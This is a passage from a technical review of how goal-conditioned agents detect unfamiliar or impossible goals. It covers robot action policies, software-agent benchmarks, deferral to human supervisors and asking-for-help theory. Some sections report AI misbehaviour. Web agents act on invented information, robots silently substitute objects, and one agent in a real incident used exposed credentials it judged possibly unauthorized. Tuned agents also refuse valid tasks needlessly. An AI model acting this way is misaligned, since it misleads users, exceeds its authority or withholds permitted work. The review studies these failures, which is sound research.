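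Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts like such a group, because its layers average over many units. In a test on handwritten digits with ten networks of each width, accuracy stayed about the same, but wider networks disagreed less on both digits and pictures of clothing. The AUROC for telling the two apart still improved slightly. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can stay high while all the scores shrink. Suppose disagreement falls from 0.02 to 0.002 on digits and from 0.20 to 0.05 on clothing. The ranking is unchanged, but a threshold of 0.1 carried over from the smaller networks misses the clothing. Designers therefore need to reset the threshold whenever they change the network.

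The effect on detection varies with the data. Kirsch notes that *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports much worse detection for similar ensembles of wider networks trained on photographs, but not for those trained on digits. That paper also finds that ten-network ensembles trained on fewer than a thousand photographs became less uncertain as the training set shrank further, the opposite of what a detector needs. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensemble members barely disagreed even on shifted data where their errors grew.

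Kirsch also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, saying that every random start leads to the same trained function. That holds only if the networks start from the same function, for instance one that always outputs zero. Zanger and colleagues analyze infinitely wide networks that start from different functions, and these keep disagreeing where data are missing. Their ensembles also rejected doors well, so the collapse is not inevitable.

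Designers can try to restore the disagreement. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) trains each classifier to slightly favour a different class, so the members disagree unless data override these preferences. For goals, each member could favour a different door colour, although nobody appears to have tested this. Kirsch instead extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one and recovered much of the lost disagreement. The smaller networks still detected unfamiliar images less well than the original network, and results on large vision models were mixed.

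### Goals that training never separated

Sometimes the training data fit two goals equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels, all of them correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or to predict what the engineer would say. Both are optimal in training, and they give different answers only on cases that would fool the engineer.

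Suppose red doors are always on the north wall in training, and the door agent learns that "red" means "north". On a new grid with a red door on the south wall, it walks north. The command is familiar, the encoder represents it accurately, and every step of the walk resembles training. Value functions that all learned "north" give similarly short estimates of the distance to the goal. Only the combination of colour and wall is new, so a detector must represent both together to detect it.

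Epistemic uncertainty was defined earlier as the kind that more data would reduce, but the data has to be of the right kind. In the buildings example, extra recordings of red and blue doors never show whether a particular building's purple door opens, but a few attempts at that door would. Young's main result is a proof that, in problems of this type, more data from familiar situations cannot reduce this uncertainty and can increase it.

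Informative examples help only once there are enough of them. In Young's model with the 90 and 10 percent doors, if one training example in a thousand involves the purple door, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 780 examples. If one in ten involves it, that much uncertainty is guaranteed to remain only through the first seven examples.

Training can also concentrate on the levels that separate the proxy goal from the true one, however rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with minimax regret, an objective that judges a policy by the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that approximately achieving this objective rules out goal misgeneralization, which is not true of average reward. In experiments, methods based on regret were more robust but did not always find a minimax regret policy. These methods need a level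 generator that can produce the separating levels.

Designers can also inspect what the agent learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which people can read as a series of yes-or-no tests. In one grid, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree's rules showed that the agent had solved the grid without learning to seek the goal, and the researchers then built test grids with the goal and lava in varying places. However, this agent had no goal input, and the rules of a large neural network are much harder to read.

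### When detection can be learned at all

Any detector that learns only from familiar goals relies on an assumption about the unfamiliar ones. Suppose two worlds have identical training data about red, blue and green doors, but purple doors open normally in the first and are locked in the second. The designer builds the same detector in both worlds, and it flags a purple command with some probability q. It then wrongly refuses a feasible goal with probability q in the first world, and wrongly accepts an infeasible one with probability 1 − q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the detector is wrong about purple commands at least half the time, however many recordings of the familiar doors it learns from.

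A detector can also miss an unfamiliar goal when users describe it in the same words as a familiar one. If users sometimes say "the bright door" to mean a familiar red door and sometimes an unfamiliar yellow one, a detector that receives only those words has to treat both requests the same way.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) studies such limits using the theory of probably approximately correct learning. Broadly, a problem is learnable in this theory if some algorithm, given enough examples, is very likely to come close to the best possible performance. Fang finds a condition that any learnable detection problem must satisfy and uses it to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several settings. Fang also finds that some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in some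 practical cases.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one number of examples to be enough for every case the detector might face. They also consider non-uniform learnability, where that number can depend on the case, and show that this makes detection learnable in several settings where it was impossible under the uniform definition.

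Suppose a detector flags any goal whose embedding is further than r from that of every training goal, and the designer shrinks r as the training set grows. If every bad goal is at least a distance d from the familiar ones, the detector eventually catches them all. It needs more data when d is smaller, so no fixed amount is enough for every d. If the encoder gives a bad goal the same embedding as a familiar one, d is zero and the detector never catches it.

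## Robots and software agents given impossible instructions

An agent could reject some bad goals without measuring how familiar they are. A robot arm cannot eat, so an agent that understood the instruction "eat the cream cheese" could reject it. Many recent agents contain a large language model with a good deal of this general knowledge, but most of those tested do not refuse such instructions. These agents are goal-conditioned in the strict sense, and the tests change the goal rather than only the state.

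### Six robot policies in one kitchen

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests six vision-language-action (VLA) policies on empty, meaningless and impossible instructions. These policies turn camera images, a robot arm's position and a written instruction into movements. The six are π0.5, SmolVLA, Fast-WAM, Evo-1 and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, one official and one that the researchers trained further.

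All the tests took place in LIBERO-Goal, one of the task sets from the LangForce experiments. Its ten tasks, such as putting the bowl on the plate or turning on the stove, share one simulated kitchen, so only the instruction reveals which task the user wants. Jang and colleagues chose 200 starting states and ran every instruction from each of them with the same random seeds, so that only the words differed between runs. The main conditions were:

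- **Empty:** no text at all.
- **Neutral or nonsense:** "do something" or "xxx".
- **Absent object:** for example, "open the refrigerator door" in a kitchen with no refrigerator.
- **Impossible action:** for example, "paint the cabinet red" or "throw the bowl at the wall".
- **Another task:** the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen.

The right response to all but the last is to hold still. A run counted as a non-start only if the robot completed none of the ten tasks, its fingers touched nothing but the table, and its arm stayed within 5 cm of where it began. The movement limit matters because SmolVLA, given "do something", touched nothing in 153 of 200 runs but typically moved its arm about 42 cm in them. A test that checked only for contact would have counted those runs as refusals.

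None of the six policies stayed still in any of its 200 runs with an empty instruction. Five completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5 to 94.0 percent of runs. SmolVLA did so in only 2.5 percent, but the stove was the first thing it touched in 198 runs. The most common actions differed between policies, but each policy's stayed the same when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx". π0.5, for example, put the bowl on the plate in 119 of its 200 empty-instruction runs.

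The usual measure of success counts only the task that the starting state was designed for, so it misses most of this behaviour. With an empty instruction, the further-trained GR00T completed that task in 6.5 percent of runs, but it completed some task in 63.0 percent.

Jang and colleagues ran the other-task and impossible-action conditions on the two GR00T policies only. Given the instruction for another task, the policies carried it out in 92.0 and 96.0 percent of runs, so the wording clearly affected which task they did. When the action was impossible, neither policy held still in any run, and they completed some other task in 61.0 and 73.0 percent of runs. The absent-object sentences were tested on the further-trained version, which completed a task in 63.5 percent of runs and never failed to start.

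This fits how such policies learn. Each training recording begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has carried it out, and some developers also delete the moments when the arm is motionless. The data therefore contain no example in which the right response is to hold still.

The finding about impossible actions comes from two policies with the same architecture, and all the results come from one simulated kitchen. Chance also strongly affected single runs. With an empty instruction, two runs from the same starting state with different random seeds ended the same way only 47 to 65 percent of the time. The totals varied less, and the non-start rate stayed at zero.

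### Three ways to keep the arm still

The simplest safeguard is to block all movement when there is no instruction. But the robot could still act on "do something", and π0.5 completed a task in 180 of 200 runs with that instruction. Jang and colleagues tried three remedies that could cover more cases.

The first approach was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of every instruction. This never kept any of the six policies from starting to move. Three completed unrequested tasks more often with the sentence than without it, and SmolVLA almost stopped following valid instructions. The policies treated the sentence as part of the task description.

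The second remedy was a gate that runs once, before the robot moves. It has the policy generate two plans from the same image and random seed, one for the user's instruction and one for an empty instruction. If the plans are nearly the same, the instruction has made almost no difference, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole run. To set the threshold, Jang and colleagues repeated the same instruction with different seeds, measured the distances between the resulting plans, and took the 95th percentile, which was 1.18 for the further-trained GR00T. The median distance from the empty-instruction plan was 0.23 for "do something", 0.18 for "xxx" and 2.67 for real instructions, so the gate could easily separate real instructions from the other two.

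The table gives the results for both remedies as percentages. "Held still" covers the empty instruction, "do something" and "xxx". The last three columns give success on valid instructions.

| Policy | Completed a task on an empty instruction | Held still with the gate | Success, no remedy | Success, with the sentence | Success, with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 66.0–100 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 73.5 |
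| GR00T (further trained) | 63.0 | 98.5–100 | 92.5 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| Evo-1 | 56.5 | 100 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| GR00T (official) | 43.5 | 99.0–100 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5 | 96.0–100 | 95.5 | 82.0 | 95.5 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 100 | 75.5 | 1.0 | 67.5 |

The 100 percent figure for the empty instruction is automatic, because the gate compares a plan with itself. The gate worked well on the other two inputs for every policy except π0.5, where it let through 34.0 percent of the "xxx" runs and wrongly held the arm still on 22.0 percent of valid instructions. Those mistakes fell mostly on three tasks, including the one π0.5 tends to do by default. A request for something the policy would do anyway barely changes its plan, so the gate treats it like an empty instruction. The starting states used to set the threshold included the 200 test states, which may have slightly inflated the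 gate's results.

The third remedy was further training. Jang and colleagues trained GR00T on 200 demonstrations. In 15 percent of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and the recorded movement with no movement. They repeated the training with three random seeds. In 1,800 runs on the empty instruction, "do something" and "xxx", the resulting policies never completed a task, and they touched nothing in at least 98 percent of the runs for each instruction. They still succeeded on 91.5 to 95.0 percent of valid instructions.

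However, their arms did not reliably stay in place. Small movements added up over the 300 steps of a run, and the non-start rate was 87.5 to 100 percent for one seed, 25 to 81 percent for another and 1 to 57 percent for the third. These ranges include six sentences that were not used in training, such as "the sky is blue", so the training carried over to new sentences that do not describe a task.

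The effect of the training did not carry over to sentences that describe a task the robot cannot do. When the instruction named an absent object, all three policies had a non-start rate of 0.0 percent, and they completed some other task in 66 to 70 percent of runs, slightly more than the policy that had no such training. Jang and colleagues conclude that the training taught the policies to recognize sentences that don't describe a task, but not to judge whether the robot can carry out a task.

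In their discussion they add that no remedy stopped the arm from starting on infeasible sentences, but the only remedy in the experiments they list is further training on such sentences. How the gate would perform is unknown. It measures whether the words change the plan, not whether the plan makes sense, so it would pass "open the refrigerator door" if that sentence sent the arm somewhere new. It would hold the arm only if the policy fell back on its default plan, which could happen for some sentences and not others.

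### Telling refusal from failure

A robot may leave an impossible task unfinished because it tried and failed, not because it refused. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) call this Failed Persistence. They altered instructions for LIBERO tasks to create 1,413 conflicts of four kinds: instructions that contradicted themselves, named an absent object, described a false arrangement of objects, or asked for something physically impossible. They ran eight VLA policies on each altered instruction and on the original, from the same starting state.

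The policies completed the original task less often in the conflict runs. The drop was 17.3 percentage points for π0.5 and 56.2 for OpenVLA, with the others in between. But π0.5 still completed the original task in 77.2 percent of the conflict runs. If an instruction names an object that isn't there, completing the original task usually means the robot has used a different object without reporting it.

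To study the remaining runs, Hou and colleagues kept only the cases where the policy succeeded on the original instruction and failed on the altered one. The policy could evidently do the task, so its failure needed another explanation. They compared the two runs on three measures:

- **Approach:** how much closer the gripper came to the original object, as a share of how much closer it came in the successful run. If it closed 28 cm of the gap in the successful run and 21 cm in the failed one, the score is 0.75.
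- **Early path:** how similar the arm's positions were over the first 20 actions, from 0 to 1.
- **Suppression:** how much smaller the movements were, with 0 for no reduction and 1 for a motionless arm.

In these failures, the eight policies' average approach scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.74, and their average suppression scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.37. A robot that refused by holding still would score 0 on approach and 1 on suppression. Individual runs varied widely, so some may have been closer to refusal, but most of the failures were not.

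The early-path score, 0.65 to 0.85 on average, is weaker evidence, because all the runs begin at the same place and a high score early on may have little to do with intent. The score equals exp(−d/10), where d is the average distance between the matched paths in centimetres. If the arm in the successful run moves steadily to a point 5 cm away during the first 20 actions, an arm that never moved would be at most 2.5 cm from that path on average, and would score at least 0.78. Hou and colleagues advise reading the measures together.

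They also tried a prompt asking the policy to check the task's premises and not to act if it found a conflict. No policy improved on every measure of behaviour. With the prompt, π0-FAST's rate of completing the original task in conflict runs fell by 20.8 percentage points, but its success rate on valid instructions fell by 38.8. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt made these two policies generally less capable rather than more selective, as the added sentence did to SmolVLA.

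### Adding a way to say no

Most VLA policies have no output for refusing an instruction. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) added one in *RationalVLA*, a system that controls a robot arm. A language model processes the instruction and the scene, and a separate policy moves the arm. The researchers added two symbols to the language model's vocabulary, one for acting and one for rejecting. When the model produces the acting symbol, its internal representation of that symbol passes to the policy as the goal. When it produces the rejecting symbol, the policy receives a vector of zeros, and the arm stops.

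The training data included more than 14,000 defective instructions. Most were made by changing a word in a valid instruction, such as turning "push the blue block" into "push the orange block" when there was no orange block. The defects were of six kinds: wrong appearance, wrong shape or size, missing objects, movements the arm cannot make, unsafe requests and irrelevant requests. Song and colleagues held back 159 instructions for testing, but these had the same six kinds of defect.

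Each test began with a defective instruction, followed by five valid tasks in new wording. The table gives how many of the five tasks each system completed in a row, on average, with and without the defective instruction.

| System | Without a defective instruction | With one |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor, a policy alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| RoboFlamingo, a single VLA policy | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o as a filter in front of 3D Diffuser Actor | 1.42 | 1.30 |
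| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA was well ahead, but by about the same amount as without any defective instructions, so its advantage comes mainly from understanding the new wording rather than from refusing well. It also lost 0.22 tasks from the defective instruction, slightly more than the 0.12 the GPT-4o filter lost.

The test measures refusal only indirectly, because Song and colleagues did not score the response to the defective instruction. A robot can act wrongly on that instruction and still do well on later tasks. In one run, RoboFlamingo was asked to lift an orange block but lifted a red one and put it in a cabinet, which spoiled the next task. Yet its average score fell by only 0.07 tasks. The scores also do not distinguish valid tasks that RationalVLA refused from those it attempted and failed.

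On a real robot arm, Song and colleagues paired a defective instruction, such as "lift the watermelon" with no watermelon present, with a valid one. RationalVLA completed the valid task in 80 percent of trials, against 8.3 percent for GPT-4o with the separate policy. Again, much of that gap existed without the defective instructions, since the two scored 85.0 and 16.7 percent on reworded valid tasks alone.

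RationalVLA trained on requests for missing objects, while the further-trained GR00T policies trained only on sentences that describe no task. This may explain why only RationalVLA learned to decline requests for missing objects. But the systems differ in many other ways, and neither experiment tested impossible instructions that looked like tasks but were of a kind absent from training.

### Giving up too early

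The robot in the kitchen tests could see at once that an object was missing, but a robot sent to another room has to go and look. People often get locations wrong. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven attempts. The researchers built a navigation test from scans of real buildings. They took valid instructions, used a language model to replace the target with a plausible object, and ran an image model over every view of the room to check that the new object was absent. In a manual check of 5 percent of the pairs, fewer than 2 percent had errors. The final test used 718 valid instructions and an altered version of each, in buildings that were new to the agents.

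The agent must reach the right room, search it, and answer "found" or "not found". Su and colleagues added the "not found" answer to DUET, an existing agent that learns by copying example routes, and trained it on reference searches. The resulting agent often gave up too early. Many routes through a room are reasonable, and the examples don't mark when a search has covered enough, so the agent can learn little from them about when to stop.

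Their main score therefore penalizes searches that are too short or too long. It is zero unless the agent reaches the room and answers correctly. Otherwise, it is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, multiplied by a factor that is 1 when the search is as long as the reference and falls to a half when it is half or twice as long.

DUET scored 4.2 out of 100. ROAM, Su and colleagues' system, scored 6.1 using a trained navigator to find the room and a language model to direct the search. Agents that relied on a language model throughout scored 1.0 to 3.2, and one reached the right room in only 8.2 percent of episodes.

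These scores are low partly because an agent had to both reach the right room and give the right answer. DUET reached the right room in 53.8 percent of episodes and did both in 33.8 percent, so its answer was right about 63 percent of the time once it was in the room. For ROAM the figure is about 64 percent, or 66 percent with GPT-4o directing the search in place of GPT-3.5. Half of the instructions were valid, so an agent that always gave the same answer would have been right about half the time.

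ROAM also reported "not found" when the object was there. Most of these errors were failures of navigation, since in 55.7 percent of them ROAM had never reached the right room. Another 31.0 percent came from uncertain object recognition, and 13.3 percent from poor control of the search. An agent that can refuse may therefore report an object as absent when it has only failed to find it, and a user told "there is no plate" cannot tell which has happened.

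### Software agents on unreachable goals

Software agents that operate websites and computers also receive impossible instructions, such as a request to change a form field that does not exist. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran agents on several existing benchmarks and stopped them once the available information showed that the goal was unreachable. They then gave different language models everything the agent had seen up to that point and asked for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, sorted the answers into three groups: those that acted on invented information, such as clicking a button that was not there; those that reported the problem; and those that did neither.

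The table shows the results for unreachable goals, in percent. Zhang and colleagues report the first column directly. The other two follow from their average scores, where each answer scores 0, ½ or 1 depending on its group.

| Model | Acted on invented information | Kept looking without reporting | Reported the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 35 | 24 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | 12 |
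| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46 | 41 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 | 33 | 2 |

DeepSeek-reasoner could not process some of the longest cases, so its figures are not fully comparable with those of the other models. The judge's labels matched those of human annotators on about 76 percent of a sample of 160, so small differences between models mean little. But no model in the table except DeepSeek-reasoner reported the problem in more than about a fifth of cases. An agent that keeps looking does less harm than one that invents a button, but it wastes the user's time.

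These models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested the more recent GPT-5.5 and measured separately whether it noticed the obstacle and whether it responded properly. They altered valid tasks from two benchmarks, one covering work in a computer terminal and the other customer service in a shop. In one example, the agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. A response counted as correct only if the agent identified the obstacle, invented no result, and itself abandoned the task for the right reason.

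On 64 blocked terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 (84.4 percent) but responded correctly in only 26 (40.6 percent). Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring, which also rejects refusals made for the wrong reason. The gap still shows that recognizing an obstacle is not enough to make an agent stop. Chen and colleagues cite a real case from OpenAI's investigation of the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

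Chen and colleagues then tried to close the gap without retraining the model. They used an automated search that changed the software around it, such as its prompts and stopping rules, and kept whichever version scored best over eight rounds. When they rewarded only correct refusals, the rate rose from 45.3 to 93.8 percent on the terminal tasks and from 42.2 to 60.9 percent on the shop tasks.

These tasks were used to choose the versions, and the gain did not carry over to new tasks. The chosen version correctly refused 8 of 32 new blocked shop tasks, the same number as the original. It solved only 9 of 32 new valid tasks, while the original solved 19. The additional failures may not all have been refusals, but on the valid terminal tasks, this kind of search produced more needless refusals than one that also rewarded solving valid tasks (4.4 versus 0.7 percent).

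The second kind of search did better on the shop tasks. The version it chose solved 19 of the 32 new valid tasks, refused none of them, and correctly refused 10 of the 32 blocked ones. That is only two more correct refusals than the original version made, and the difference could easily be chance because each task was run once. Chen and colleagues did not test refusals on new terminal tasks, so the largest gain in the study may not hold outside the tasks that produced it.

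Rewarding refusals can also give an agent credit for refusals it did not make. In one test, a simple count gave 53 correct refusals out of 64, but the surrounding software, not the agent, had written all 53 messages abandoning the task. A user might not mind where a refusal comes from, but the count would not have measured the agent's own judgement.

### Reasons and scores

Reasoning about a task and measuring uncertainty catch different kinds of bad goals. If the door agent's grid has no purple door, an agent that can see the grid and understand the command has enough information to refuse, whatever appeared in training. If the door is there but the agent would walk to a red one, reasoning about the task gives no reason to refuse, and only an estimate of the agent's own competence could catch the error. Chen and colleagues also distinguish what a task permits from what an agent can do, and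 their tests don't count a failed attempt at a valid task as a missed refusal.

The reverse could happen with "eat the cream cheese" in the LIBERO kitchen. If the policy puts the cheese in the bowl instead, it may predict its actions with as much certainty as on a normal run, so an uncertainty score like INSIGHT's could stay low.

Unlike a score, a verbal refusal has no threshold to adjust, so designers can only change the prompt or the training. The effects can be unpredictable, as the robot tests with added instructions showed. KnowNo combines the two approaches by applying a calibrated cutoff to a language model's proposals.

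Agents can also express their reasoning as a probability that the task is possible. Chen and colleagues asked for this probability separately from the agent's work. On new terminal tasks, it separated possible from impossible tasks with an AUROC of 0.89 before the search for better software and 0.88 after it, although the agent's behaviour on the search tasks had changed a great deal. On the shop tasks, the AUROC was 0.63 before the search, and 0.86 and 0.83 for the two chosen versions. Those two versions solved 9 and 19 of the same 32 valid tasks, so they behaved very differently despite similar estimates. Stopping the agent whenever its stated probability fell below a threshold might make use of the better estimates, but the study did not use the estimates in the agent's decisions.

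When an agent gives a reason for refusing, such as "Only five records ever existed," the user can see what to correct, whereas a high uncertainty score shows only that something may be wrong.

Neither method does well when the obstacle appears late. Some of the blocked tasks looked normal until the agent had started, for example when an order turned out to belong to a different customer. The agent properly abandoned none of 11 new shop tasks of this kind, whether it used the original software or either of the chosen versions. A score computed before the first action would also have missed them, because they still looked like valid requests.

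## Handing flagged goals to a human

Once a detector flags a goal, somebody has to decide what the agent does about it, and many designers leave that decision to a person. Deferring to a supervisor prevents dangerous errors only if five premises hold:

1. The dangerous errors fall on out-of-support goals.
2. The detector flags those goals.
3. The flag comes before the agent does anything irreversible.
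4. The supervisor then decides well.
5. The requests are few enough for the supervisor to answer.

If 90 percent of dangerous errors satisfied each premise, independently of the others, deferral would prevent 0.9⁵ of them, or 59 percent.

Agents fail more often on unfamiliar goals, but they also fail on familiar ones. On the simulated robot tasks, GOAT failed on 32 percent of unfamiliar goals and 10 percent of familiar ones. If 95 percent of a user's commands were familiar, about 85 percent of its failures would be on familiar goals, which even a perfect familiarity test would accept. The benchmark does not record which failures would be dangerous, so the share could be different for dangerous failures.

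Detectors flag some of the goals an agent will get wrong. Using disagreement among value functions as a detector nearly doubled the return in the coloured-door experiment, although every colour was familiar. But when the objects changed, the INSIGHT classifier missed more than half of the steps that needed help, and no score can distinguish two commands that share an embedding.

A score computed from the command and the starting state is available before the agent moves, so the agent can hand any goal the score flags to a human in time. Scores updated as the state changes can come too late. The CoinRun agent, for example, mostly asked for help after it had passed the coin. Some obstacles also appear only after the agent has started.

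The last two premises depend on the supervisor, and they affect each other, because a person who gets too many requests decides less well.

### Learning when errors are permanent

In some problems an agent cannot learn safely by itself. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give an example called "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has no way to tell which is which, and trying one to find out may leave it with low reward forever.

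*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) adds a mentor. At each of T steps, the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as an error nobody can repair. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's performance and its own.

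The usual standard in learning theory is only that average regret per step shrinks towards zero, which is too weak here. Suppose an agent adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe at every step. Over 10,000 steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to shrink towards zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

They first show that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. To do better, the agent must be able to learn the mentor's policy, which has to come from a known and sufficiently simple class of rules. It also needs to apply what it learns in one situation to others.

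Plaut and colleagues call this second requirement local generalization. For any two situations s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here π(s) is the mentor's action in s, μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. The left side is how much that probability changes if the agent uses the mentor's action from s′ in s. If L is 2 and the situations are 0.05 apart, using the action from s′ lowers the probability by at most 0.1.

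The 2025 algorithm uses this assumption to decide when to ask:

1. A learning program predicts the mentor's action in the current situation.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is more than ε, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

The agent also occasionally asks the mentor at random, to keep training the program. When a prediction is wrong but passes the distance check, the mentor chose the same action somewhere within ε, so the mistake adds at most Lε to the regret. If the program makes R wrong predictions on average, the total regret is at most LεR. A smaller ε makes the agent safer but requires more stored answers to cover the same space. With answers spaced 0.1 apart, a unit square takes about 100 of them and a six-dimensional unit cube takes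 about a million.

Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. They run the agent and the mentor separately from the same start, so an agent that enters Hell loses reward at every later step. Under some earlier definitions of regret, only its behavior in Hell would count. The agent's reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret.

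With the best choice of ε, the shortfall in reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question therefore shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table sets all constant factors in this formula to 1, so it shows the trend but does not predict any real agent's behaviour.

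| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on asking constantly when n is large. Their agent starts without recorded data, and they suggest that having some could considerably reduce the number of questions. The bounds are upper limits, and an agent that meets only a small part of its space would ask fewer questions.

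The theorems measure the agent against its mentor, so they give little information about whether the supervisor decides well. An agent with a careless mentor is only guaranteed to do about as well as that mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can come to outperform a suboptimal mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes a finite number of states and possible worlds.

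### Who measures the distance between goals

The algorithm needs to know how far the current situation is from the nearest stored one. Plaut and colleagues assume the agent can look up this distance, and do not say how to compute it. They compare this assumption to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and call building one a major open problem.

The distance also has to reflect risk. In their example, two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, an encoding that treated size as an ordinary number would break the assumption by placing the two spots close together despite their different risks. A better encoding would place them far apart.

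The theorems cover any description of the agent's situation, so a designer could include the goal in that description. The obvious way to measure the distance between two commands is to use the distance between their embeddings. Suppose the encoder places "the door that isn't red" 0.01 away from "the red door", and the mentor's action for one is completely wrong for the other, a loss of 1. Local generalization then requires L to be at least 100. To keep the loss from each wrong prediction below 0.1, ε must be below 0.001, so the agent will ask about nearly everything.

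If the two embeddings are identical, no value of L is large enough. Plaut and colleagues report that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor follows a simple rule. The guarantee therefore depends on the goal encoder, which is also where many detectors fail. A designer could define the distances between six door colours by hand, but free-form sentences would need an encoder that someone had checked for giving different goals the same embedding.

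### Handing over control on 19 tasks

YRC-Bench, a benchmark for yielding and requesting control, tests agents that must decide when to hand over control without a perfect distance measure. Danesh and colleagues, who created it, compared 23 methods, including ones based on confidence, novelty and chance, and trained and tested more than 2,600 hand-over policies.

They used the policy that had access to the test tasks and the expert as a reference for the best achievable result. They did not use people, arguing that people find it hard to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help.

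| Group | Change between training and testing | Ordinary methods against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, 3 grid tasks | Larger grids, wider lava gaps | Close on two tasks |
| Procgen, 11 video games | Easy levels, then hard ones | Close on one game, a climbing game |
| CLIPort, 5 robot-arm tasks | New object shapes and colours | Not close on any task |

CLIPort is the only group with written instructions, so it is the most relevant to goal-conditioned agents. The instructions named new combinations of objects, so both the state and the goal could be unfamiliar. When the robot had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, even the weakest version of the reference policy scored 0.83, while the best ordinary method scored 0.73. On the other four tasks, the reference policy led by at least 21 to 40 percent.

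The two MiniGrid tasks where the approach succeeded have simple structures. In one, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal, so a single bad decision does a lot of harm and is easy to prevent. In the other, falling into lava ends the attempt, and Danesh and colleagues suggest that this makes it easy to tell the agent's confident moves from its uncertain ones.

Confidence scores significantly outperformed the novelty score, Deep SVDD, in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that designers should not assume a novelty detector is the better choice. However, they left Deep SVDD at its default settings. They also describe it inconsistently, with the agent handing over when the novelty score is high in the main text and when it is low in the appendix. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against novelty detectors in general.

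In 15 environments, the reference policy did better with the raw observations than with the agent's internal signals alone. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act by itself does not learn easily usable signs of its own uncertainty.

Deferral is easier in the benchmark than it would be in real use, because the benchmark's experts are programs. Danesh and colleagues trained the experts for the grids and games on the test tasks, and for the robot arm they used hand-written rules that solve each task. These experts take over immediately and never tire, and the penalty for using them is the same at every step. Danesh and colleagues list the lack of human variability and the fixed penalty among the benchmark's limits.

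### How well people decide

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation and compared how much more of the tunnel the robot covered with and without the intervention. Nineteen of them also rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

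| Group | People | Area covered, against the robot alone | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 11 | No significant difference | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | Larger | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | Larger | 6.8 |

Novices were as confident as experts, but the robot did no better with their help than when it was left to continue. They stepped in earlier, usually when the robot stopped or came close to an obstacle, while more experienced people gave it time to recover. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognizing that it would struggle there. In another, the robot covered more ground alone than with help, because it had no serious trouble until late in the mission and only a few people spotted the mistake it then made.

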